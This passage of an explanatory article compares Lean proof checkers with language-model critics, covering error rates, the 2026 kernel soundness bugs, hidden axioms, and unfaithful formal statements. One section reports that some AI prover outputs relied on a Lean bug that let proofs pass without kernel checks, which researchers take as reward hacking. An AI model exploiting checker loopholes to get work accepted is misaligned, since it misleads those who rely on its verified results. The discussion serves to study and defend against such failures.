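# False acceptance and false rejection: proof checkers compared with language-model critics

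## Proof checkers, language-model critics and their two kinds of error

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted assumptions by valid steps. Mathematicians traditionally check each other's proofs by reading them. Two kinds of software can now do part of this work. A *proof checker* is a program that mechanically tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, a notation as strict as a programming language. A *critic* is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reads a proof and judges whether it is correct. Researchers also call a critic a judge, a grader or a verifier. Both proof checkers and critics can accept a flawed argument or fail to accept a valid one.

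Proof checkers are decades older than language models. Mathematicians have used Mizar, Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq, among others, and the most popular today is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. For a long time, the obstacle to formalizing proofs was labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. *Autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by AI, has reduced that labour. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its system had generated in 11 days. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Human referees cannot keep up with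 that rate, so it now matters a great deal how often the automated checks are wrong.

### A theorem in Lean

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's manual, contains this complete theorem:

```
theorem excluded_middle (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬ P := Classical.em P
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which consists of the theorem's name, an arbitrary proposition P, and the claim "P or not P". Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here just cites a result already in Lean.

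A statement can stand in Lean without any proof, and it can be false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, and only a purported proof of it would fail to compile.

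Longer proofs usually consist of *tactics*, commands such as "split into cases" or "rewrite using this equation", which transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. Lean runs the tactics and builds from them an explicit proof object. The *kernel*, a small trusted core of the program, then tests whether that object really proves the statement. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, this design means that users need not trust the tactics: a faulty tactic produces a faulty object, which the kernel rejects. (A bug in the kernel itself is another matter.)

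Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. By Hales's count, it now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which any proof may cite. Formalizing a claim about objects that Mathlib lacks requires someone, or some AI system, to define them first, which limits what is practical to formalize. A recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

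The last term is `sorry`, which Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes as a temporary placeholder for an unfinished proof. Lean accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning. The placeholder relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, so a theorem that depends on it, even indirectly, remains unproved. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even when a lemma it relies on uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence.

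### One written proof, two checks

Take a short proof in ordinary prose:

> Let m and n be natural numbers, with n even. Then n = k + k for some k, so mn = mk + mk, and therefore mn is even.

The *formal pipeline* is the whole route from such a text to a checker's verdict. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe one that they built to give undergraduates feedback on linear algebra proofs. A language model first cuts the text into its smallest steps and labels each as a declaration ("let m and n be natural numbers") or an assertion ("mn = mk + mk"). A second module writes each assertion as a Lean lemma with `sorry` where the proof should go. Treated the same way, the theorem as a whole becomes:

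```
theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean then has to *elaborate* the statement, which means parsing it and working out the type of every symbol. A misspelt name or a missing import is enough to stop the process here. If elaboration succeeds, a prover (again a language model) tries to replace `sorry` with a real proof. When the code fails to compile, the prover tries again with the error message in hand, up to a fixed number of attempts. One proof that would do is:

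```
theorem even_product (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨m * k, by rw [hk, mul_add]⟩
```

The `obtain` line extracts the number k from the assumption that n is even. The `exact` line gives mk as the number whose double is mn, and verifies this by substituting k + k for n and multiplying out. In LeanSide, a final module assembles the proved lemmas and checks whether together they prove the theorem.

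*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline that researchers use for problems with a final answer. The pipeline extracts the answer, translates the problem and answer into a Lean statement, elaborates the statement, and searches for a proof. Any of these stages can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

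A critic skips all of this. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt of a plain critic used as a baseline. The model receives the problem and the numbered steps of the proof, and is told to look for wrong equations, invalid deductions and unjustified claims. It may reply only "correct" or with the number of the first faulty step. Such a critic works on any topic the model can read about, whether or not Mathlib covers it, but nothing guarantees that its verdict is right.

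The meaning of a critic's verdict also depends on its prompt. *FaithSieve*'s critic has to treat any unjustified claim as an error. The critic in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) has to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a standard grading scheme. The first critic could therefore reject a proof with one small gap and the second could accept it, without either making a mistake.

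### True, valid, faithful

Someone who asks whether a proof is right may mean any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether the theorem is true, whether the written argument is valid, or whether the formal statement is *faithful*, meaning that it makes the same claim as the written statement.

A true theorem can have a bad argument. Suppose a student writes, "Since n is even, 2 divides both m and n, so 2 divides mn." The conclusion is true, but the reasoning is wrong because m might be 3. A critic that reads the argument should reject it. A pipeline that looks for any proof of the theorem will accept the argument, because the prover can cite `Even.mul_left` from Mathlib. Wang and colleagues give the general pattern, which is that if a text argues from a to b and then from b to c, proving formally that a implies c does not verify either step.

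A correct final answer is also a poor substitute for a checked argument. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which language models certify a solution step by step or decline to. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key, but other language models that audited the certified reasoning without seeing the key accepted only 61–68% of it. These auditors also make mistakes, so the gap does not measure how many of the proofs were bad.

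A faithful translation preserves wrong claims as well as right ones. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with real numbers a > b and b > c. A text that concludes a > c should become a true Lean statement, and one that wrongly concludes c > a should become a false one, because a translator that corrects the error removes what the check was supposed to find. This happened in LeanSide, where some students made small errors, such as leaving out a transpose, that made the dimensions of their matrices incompatible. Lean would not compile the faithful version, and the loop that repairs compilation errors also corrected the students' mathematics.

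The kernel offers no protection here because it works only with the formal statement. The Lean Language Reference accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The project behind *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) divided its work in the same way. It assigned a "refuter" to challenge proposed statements as false, vacuous or wrong in scope, and still relied on the human authors to review the meaning.

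### "Not proved" and "refuted"

A failed proof search gives very little information about whether a statement is true. To refute the statement, the prover must prove its negation, and the kernel checks that proof like any other. For a claim about all numbers, one counterexample is enough. Lean's `decide` tactic, which tries to settle a proposition by computation, distinguishes refutation from failure in its error messages. Given 1 ≠ 1, it reports that it has proved the proposition false, but when it cannot compute a proposition's truth value, it reports only that it failed.

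A formal statement can end up proved, refuted or undecided. Bourigault and colleagues note that a proof attempt can fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the statement is ill-typed, a library fact is missing or the search ran out of time. Wang and colleagues stop each proof search after ten minutes and record a timeout as inconclusive. In *ProofFlow* (2025), when a proof fails, the software tries to prove the negation. If that succeeds, it attributes the fault to the written step, and otherwise to the prover. The instructions for the prover model in *h1* (2026) describe "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy and require a checkable counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation.

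The caution applies beyond Lean. In a diagnostic run of the certify-or-decline system, Gupta and colleagues found that 52 of 88 completed problems ended before the argument reached a judge. A log that recorded only "declined" would have made these problems look like rejections.

A refutation of a formal statement is evidence against the written theorem only if the formal statement is faithful to it. The counterexample a = b = c = 0 refutes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, but the theorem itself is true.

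A pipeline's *coverage* is the share of items on which it reaches a verdict, either proof or disproof. Some papers define the word more narrowly; Gupta and colleagues use it for the share of attempts that the system certifies. A critic that may answer only "correct" or "incorrect" has full coverage because it must give a verdict on every proof, including those it cannot follow.

### The error rates

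Each item is either correct or incorrect and is either accepted or rejected, which gives four counts. "Correct" means true for a theorem, valid for a written proof and faithful for a formal statement.

| | Correct item | Flawed item |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | a | b (false acceptance) |
| Not accepted | c (false rejection) | d |

Undecided items belong in the lower row, because the check did not accept them. Four measures follow:

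- False acceptance rate = b / (b + d), the share of flawed items that the check accepts.
- False rejection rate = c / (a + c), the share of correct items that it does not accept.
- Accepted-error rate = b / (a + b), the share of accepted items that are flawed.
- Balanced accuracy = 1 − ½ × (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate).

The false acceptance and false rejection rates each use one column of the table, so adding more flawed items to the pile does not by itself change them. The accepted-error rate runs across a row and does change. If p is the share of correct items in the pile, FA the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate, then:

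accepted-error rate = (1 − p) × FA / [(1 − p) × FA + p × (1 − FR)]

Bourigault and colleagues call this quantity "selective risk" and count a wrong final answer as the flaw. Other papers report its complement, precision.

Balanced accuracy combines both error rates into one number. A check that accepts everything scores 0.5, the same as one that decides by coin toss. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for comparing language-model judges, but acknowledges that the judge with the higher score may have the higher false-positive rate.

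Papers use "false positive" and "false negative" differently because they disagree about what a positive is. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a false positive is a flawed proof that the critic accepts. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), it is a valid proof that the critic rejects, because a positive there is a detected error. Wang and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They treat an incorrect proof as the positive when they score verdicts on proofs, but a faithful statement as the positive when they score their filter for translations.

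In their "false negative rate", Cornish and colleagues count only the unaltered, mostly valid reasoning steps whose formal versions the prover refuted. They do not count undecided steps, so their figure can be far lower than the false rejection rate defined above.

### An invented example

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 written proofs are correct. A critic has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 15%. A formal pipeline has rates of 0.5% and 60%. All these numbers are invented, and the counts in the table are averages, so some are fractions. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a batch with only 50 correct proofs.

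| Correct proofs in the pile | Check | Correct, accepted | Flawed, accepted | All accepted | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Critic | 255 | 70 | 325 | 22% |
| 300 | Formal pipeline | 120 | 3.5 | 123.5 | 3% |
| 50 | Critic | 42.5 | 95 | 137.5 | 69% |
| 50 | Formal pipeline | 20 | 4.75 | 24.75 | 19% |

The checks' error rates are no higher in the lower half of the table than in the upper half, but a smaller share of the submitted proofs are correct, so most of the proofs the critic accepts are flawed. Nearly one in five of the proofs the pipeline accepts is also flawed. This matters for anyone who runs a check over AI-generated attempts at hard problems, where correct proofs may be scarce.

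The critic, by contrast, has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.875 compared with about 0.70 for the pipeline, whatever the pile. The pipeline's output is cleaner, but it leaves 180 of the 300 correct proofs unaccepted, while the critic leaves 45. Which check is preferable depends on how harmful it is to miss a correct proof compared with accepting a bad one.

The raw number of acceptances is also a poor estimate of how many proofs are correct. With 300 correct proofs, the critic accepts 325, which is close to the true number, but 70 of those are flawed and 45 correct proofs are missing. With 50 correct proofs, it accepts about 138, nearly three times the true number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the general result that an imperfect judge's raw score overstates accuracy when few items are correct and understates it when most are. It proposes estimating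 the judge's two error rates on items with human labels and using them to correct the score.

Among the proofs a check accepts, the ratio of flawed to correct proofs is the original ratio multiplied by FA / (1 − FR), which is about 0.12 for the critic and 0.0125 for the pipeline. The pipeline's factor is lower because its false acceptance rate is one-twentieth of the critic's, while failing to accept 60% of correct proofs makes the factor only two and a half times larger than it would be with no false rejections. The comparison therefore depends on the pipeline's false acceptance rate of 0.5%. If that rate were about 4.7%, the proofs the pipeline accepts would have the same ratio of flawed to correct proofs as those the critic accepts. This could happen even if the kernel worked correctly, because unfaithful statements and bad arguments for true theorems would both add to the rate.

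## What can be wrong with a proof that a checker accepts

"Lean accepted the proof, so the theorem is true" is an argument with four premises:

1. Lean's logic is consistent, meaning that its rules cannot derive a contradiction.
2. The kernel implements that logic correctly.
3. The proof uses no extra axioms and no placeholders such as `sorry`.
4. The formal statement is faithful to the written theorem.

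If all four hold, the theorem is true, though the written argument for it may still be invalid.

Someone also has to run the checker, which can be hard with AI-generated proofs. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code used up all the memory on the author's computer. The author would not make any claim about the proof until it compiled, which it eventually did on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

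### The logic

In an inconsistent logic, every statement has a proof, because anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof in such a logic would be no evidence that the theorem is true.

Lean's logic is a *type theory*. Every object in it has a type, and a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. Mathematicians are generally more familiar with set theory, especially the standard axioms, ZFC. Hales points them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates ZFC into a type theory of the kind Lean uses and translates a version of that type theory back into ZFC. The translation back requires extra axioms asserting the existence of *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove there are any. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a checker for Lean, cites a similar result for Lean itself, that its logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent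 with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added.

A contradiction in Lean's rules would expose a contradiction in a well-studied extension of ordinary set theory, so the first premise is the most secure of the four. In 2026, some people worried about Lean's rules for *nested inductive types*, a complicated kind of recursive definition. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, considered the worry overblown, because the rules seemed plausible and mistakes seemed more likely in the intricate code that implements them.

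### The kernel

A *soundness bug* is a programming mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. If the false statement is a contradiction, the bug makes every statement provable.

For years this was mostly a theoretical concern. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. Breitner says that such bugs remained very rare until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. On July 22, a Lean release fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, 2026).

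Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that you always reach 1 if you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians believe this is true, but no one has proved it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that Lean defines to have no proof, and reported the problem as issue #14576. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

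According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types caused the bug. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered it by accident, because the software that translates such code for the kernel catches the error first. Triggering it required *metaprogramming*, which here means code that passes a definition directly to the kernel.

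The standard defence against kernel bugs in Lean is to export the proof and run it through an independent checker. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz disproof. It performed the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

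De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Lean's release notes on the fix (2026) give the same advice. The episode also shows that checkers are less independent when one is partly ported from another. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of these definitions was ported from that kernel.

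Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and found several. The August 2026 release notes list twelve changes to the kernel and describe five as fixes for soundness problems, including the July bugs, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's search found.

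In October, Lean began to ship with kernels that have correctness proofs, as de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The first is con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. "Consistent" here means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory that makes all of them true. No interpretation can make a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

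This guarantee depends on some assumptions. The set theory used for the model must be consistent. The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have hidden a gap in that proof. The compiler must also translate con-leche's source code correctly, and the resulting program relies on Lean's runtime system. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. The command `lake check --paranoid` now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including nanoda, con-leche and con-ron.

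Breitner's post describes an early use of con-leche, which was the checker people turned to when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some Lean users now propose.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead a user. In Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), one such bug makes Lean show its check marks beside a nonsensical proof.

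### Axioms and placeholders

Lean's `axiom` command asserts a proposition without proof. If a file contains `axiom h : P`, the kernel will accept a proof of P that only cites `h`, because deriving a conclusion from an assumption is valid. A `sorry` has the same effect.

The tactic `native_decide` is easier to overlook. It settles a claim by running compiled code and adds an axiom stating that the result is right, so a proof that uses it depends on Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

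The command `#print axioms` reveals all of these by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on up to three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so anything else on the list needs an explanation. The list can change even when the theorem does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a recheck of 26 Lean files that support a website's mathematical claims. Under the newest version of Lean, `Classical.choice` appeared on the lists of eight theorems whose published descriptions did not include it, because Lean now found a different proof of a background fact.

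*ProofGate* audited 635 released proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, of problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. None of the proofs contained a `sorry`. Eleven of Kimina's proofs used `native_decide`, and the audit found no other nonstandard axioms. For a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, the files released as miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's input statements.

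Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a worse case in the benchmark problems. They ran automated checkers over 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and flagged 199 unsound axioms, all in ProverBench, which has only 325 problems.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The tactic `apply?` could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal checks, and Lean did not show its usual warning about `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. The researchers take it as a sign that provers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each accepted proof, will exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

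The three proofs are limited evidence for that, though it may be right. They show that a model's output benefited from a bug, and a model could stumble on such a bug without looking for one. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

Comparator guards against extra axioms and against a prover that quietly changes the theorem. As de Moura explains in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the user writes a challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover submits a solution file with the proof, and comparator checks it against the challenge. Comparator allows only a conservative set of axioms and excludes `native_decide`. The user still has to make sure that the challenge states the intended theorem.

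### Statements that are false

The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the Xena post allowed a, b and c to be zero. A faithful version requires a and b to be positive:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Leaving out the two conditions is a bad mistake, but it does not make Lean accept anything wrong. If the first three premises hold, nobody can prove the resulting statement, so the result is a false rejection of a correct theorem.

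Precedence rules can cause the same kind of failure. *Maestro* (2026), which describes an AI system for developing formal proofs, includes a 2017 Putnam problem about a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. In the benchmark's Lean version, the conclusion is written as `Irrational (f 1/2)`. Lean applies f before it divides, so this means that f(1)/2 is irrational. The condition on f(2/3) forces infinitely many of the coefficients to be 1, so the series for f(1) diverges. Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, and 0/2 is rational. The formal statement is therefore false, but putting parentheses around 1/2 would fix it.

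Maestro refuted 22 benchmark problems in this way, each with a proof that Lean accepts. Most of the errors were in the translation, but one was in the original research paper. The problem based on that paper was in the arXivLean benchmark, whose maintainers later removed both problems that Maestro had refuted there.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 benchmark problems that were unprovable as written, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the 20 and the other solved two.

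Repeated failure to prove a false statement can at least lead someone to the mistake. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalize statistical learning theory with AI agents. Several rounds of the AI's own review failed to catch three false target statements. In each case the agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof, until a human constructed a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement. It calls a successful proof of a wrongly formalized goal the most dangerous failure, but its three examples are safer because the proofs never went through.

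### Statements that are too easy to prove

Now suppose that someone notices the problem with zero and tries to require that a be positive, but types `<` instead of `>`. Lean accepts the following theorem, with its complete proof:

```
theorem fermat_typo (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The hypothesis `ha` is that a is less than 0, but by the library fact `Nat.not_lt_zero`, no natural number is. `absurd` derives the conclusion from this contradiction. The proof doesn't use powers or the condition on n, and the same line would prove that a^n + b^n *equals* c^n. Logicians call a theorem *vacuous* when, like this one, it is true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

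The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axioms. Every correct kernel will accept it, because it is a valid proof of the statement as written.

This typo is more dangerous than forgetting about zero because it makes the prover succeed. An instant success gives no one a reason to reread the statement, as a failed proof would. The verdict also no longer depends on the written theorem, since the pipeline accepts even a false theorem if its translation contains a hypothesis that nothing can satisfy.

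Automated search can make the problem worse. A system that generates many translations of a theorem and keeps one it can prove will filter out the false translations but not the vacuous ones, and it may drop faithful translations that are hard to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found contradictory hypotheses in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. One problem involved the smallest period of a sequence W, and its translation included the condition that no smaller number is a period. But this condition also covered 0, which counts as a period because any sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places. No sequence could satisfy the hypotheses, so the problem had a trivial proof.

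A statement can also be too easy without being vacuous. It may cover only half of a two-part problem, for instance by stating an inequality but not when equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recount how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

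Lean's arithmetic is a common source of such mistakes. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines both division by zero and the square root of a negative real number as 0. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading version that replaces the exact equation between the number and the sum with a subtraction that stops at zero. Since 6 − 20 = 0 in the natural numbers, the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis checked 999,998 such numbers, and 3 + 3 was the correct sum only for 6. All six kernel checks on Lean's public comparator site correctly accepted the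 proof, because it proves the altered statement, and more kernels would have accepted it too.

### How often statements are unfaithful

Some of the best evidence comes from audits of benchmarks that pair each written theorem with a formal statement for AI systems to prove. *Ground False* (An and colleagues, 2026) audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, using human review, a language model that judged faithfulness, and proof and disproof attempts in Lean. It found that 104 statements (28%) were false and another 100 (27%) were unfaithful but not false, leaving 163 faithful statements, fewer than half of the total.

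Only the second group can lead to a wrong acceptance. With a sound kernel, no prover can prove the 104 false statements. A perfect prover could prove at most the other 263, and 100 of those, or 38%, would not match the written exercise. The 38% is an upper limit on the harm, since some of the 100 may be stronger than the exercise, and proving a stronger statement still establishes the exercise. Most textbook exercises are true, so an unfaithful statement usually leads to an unsupported acceptance of a true theorem. Among new conjectures or AI-generated claims, more of the theorems would be false.

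An and colleagues applied the same method to six other benchmarks and found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each were unfaithful. They attribute the spread mainly to how carefully people had curated each benchmark.

The count also depends on what an auditor treats as a mismatch. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports discrepancies between the formal and written statements for more than half of miniF2F's problems, and its corrections include cases where the formal version simplified the problem. *ProofGate* reports a misalignment rate of 15.2% for the miniF2F test problems in its audit of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It compared the meaning of texts automatically, which is cruder than a human audit, but its result came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation.

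Raw output from AI translators can be much worse than benchmarks, which have usually had some human attention. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) provides 3,752 machine translations with human labels, and only 1,142 of them (30%) mean the same thing as the original.

*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring the gap between acceptance and faithfulness. Han, Kim and colleagues gave AI systems 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level, each with a written proof, and asked for a formal statement and a formal proof. To test the formal statements, they prepared "shadow" theorems for each problem. If the intended theorem says that A implies both B and C, its shadows might be "A implies B" and "A implies C". Lean checks that the system's statement implies every shadow and that the shadows together imply the system's statement. A statement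 that drops C fails the first check, and one that adds an unwanted claim fails the second. These tests agreed with expert judgments on 98.8% of outputs.

The best system, Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model and a set of Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of its outputs also passed the shadow tests. If any departure from the intended theorem counts as a flaw, about 82% of the roughly 110 theorems that Lean accepted were flawed. The test is strict, because it also fails statements that are stronger than the original, and the theorems are harder to state than those in most benchmarks. Even so, compiling was very weak evidence that the system had proved the intended theorem.

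Some of OpenAI's manuscripts from October 2026 have a simpler gap: their Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. The Xena post counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and around 38 of them (13%) have this gap. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture.

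OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the main theorems of these papers. It released the code to accompany them, and the Xena post's author suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Lean made no mistake in these cases, but a reader would be mistaken to take "this paper comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main theorem. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, so they are not examples of a checker accepting a flawed proof either. The post's author sees no reason to expect problems in the other papers with code but notes that nobody has yet tested them all systematically.

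### Which checks address which premise

Most of the wrong acceptances on record come from failures of the fourth premise. In a single audit, *ProofGate* found no hidden placeholders among the 635 proofs, but about 15% of the statements it scored for meaning appeared to be misaligned. The kernel bugs of 2026 were serious, but the ones that de Moura describes required metaprogramming, while mistranslating a theorem takes no comparable effort. Kernel bugs could cause a larger share of wrong acceptances if provers began to look for them on their own, which is a good reason to run the checks that take little effort every time.

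| Premise | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | Proofs of consistency relative to set theory | The set theory could itself be inconsistent |
| The kernel is correct | Recheck with several up-to-date kernels, including verified ones | The kernels could share a bug, or have different bugs that one proof exploits |
| No extra axioms or placeholders | `#print axioms`, or comparator | A bug could hide a placeholder from the tools |
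| The statement is faithful | Read the statement and every definition it depends on | The reader could miss something |

The first three checks are largely mechanical, and software can help with the fourth. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built tools that search for counterexamples, look for contradictory hypotheses and flag risky subtractions and divisions. They also recommend turning off `autoImplicit`, a Lean setting that can treat a mistyped name as a new variable without reporting an error. Language models can screen statements too, but they also make errors. No tool can fully settle whether a formal statement means what its author intended, because the file does not contain that intention.

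Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The Xena post's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says, and the post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups.

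The author considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable up to a point. A random mistake in the definition of a sporadic group would probably make the classification false, and then Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a mistake that made the theorem weaker would have made the proof easier to find, so the proof is no evidence against such a mistake, and someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for one.

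## Language models as judges of whether a formal statement is faithful

A system that translates thousands of theorems produces more formal statements than people can read. Many pipelines therefore use a language-model critic to check them. The critic receives the written theorem and the Lean statement and judges whether they have the same meaning.

The pipeline is only as reliable as the critic at detecting unfaithful translations. If the critic passes a provable but unfaithful translation of a false theorem, the pipeline can accept that theorem. The invented pipeline in the first section would reach its false acceptance rate of 0.5% if translation turned 5% of the flawed items into provable statements and the critic missed one in ten of those.

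The critic's false rejections also affect the rest of the pipeline. When the critic rejects a faithful statement, that statement either never reaches the prover or goes back to the translator, which may replace it with a worse one.

### Ways to check a translation

The simplest method is *direct comparison*, in which a model sees both texts and gives a verdict. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade each pair from 0 to 10, and accept a statement only if it compiles and both models give it at least 9.

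*Back-translation* splits the judging between two models. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses it in a project to formalize the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. The first model translates the Lean statement into English, with comments removed so that it has to rely on the code itself. The second compares the English with the source. The split guards against a model detecting a mismatch but still accepting the statement.

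Both methods still depend on a language model's reading. An *equivalence proof* does not, but it needs a reference, a formal version of the theorem that someone already trusts. A program then tries to prove in Lean that the new statement and the reference imply each other. Any two provable theorems imply each other trivially, because a prover can prove either one while ignoring the other, so Zhang and colleagues require each proof to use the statement it starts from. The search for a proof also often fails. When they compared 183 pairs of statements that their judges had accepted as translations of the same theorem, the software proved 113 equivalent and left 70 unresolved.

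The shadow theorems of Han and colleagues, described in the previous section, are a more flexible version of the same idea. Their experts labelled 242 compiling outputs, of which only 43 were faithful, and the published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Check | Unfaithful statements accepted (of 199) | Faithful statements not accepted (of 43) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three language models, nine votes | 13 (7%) | 39 (91%) |
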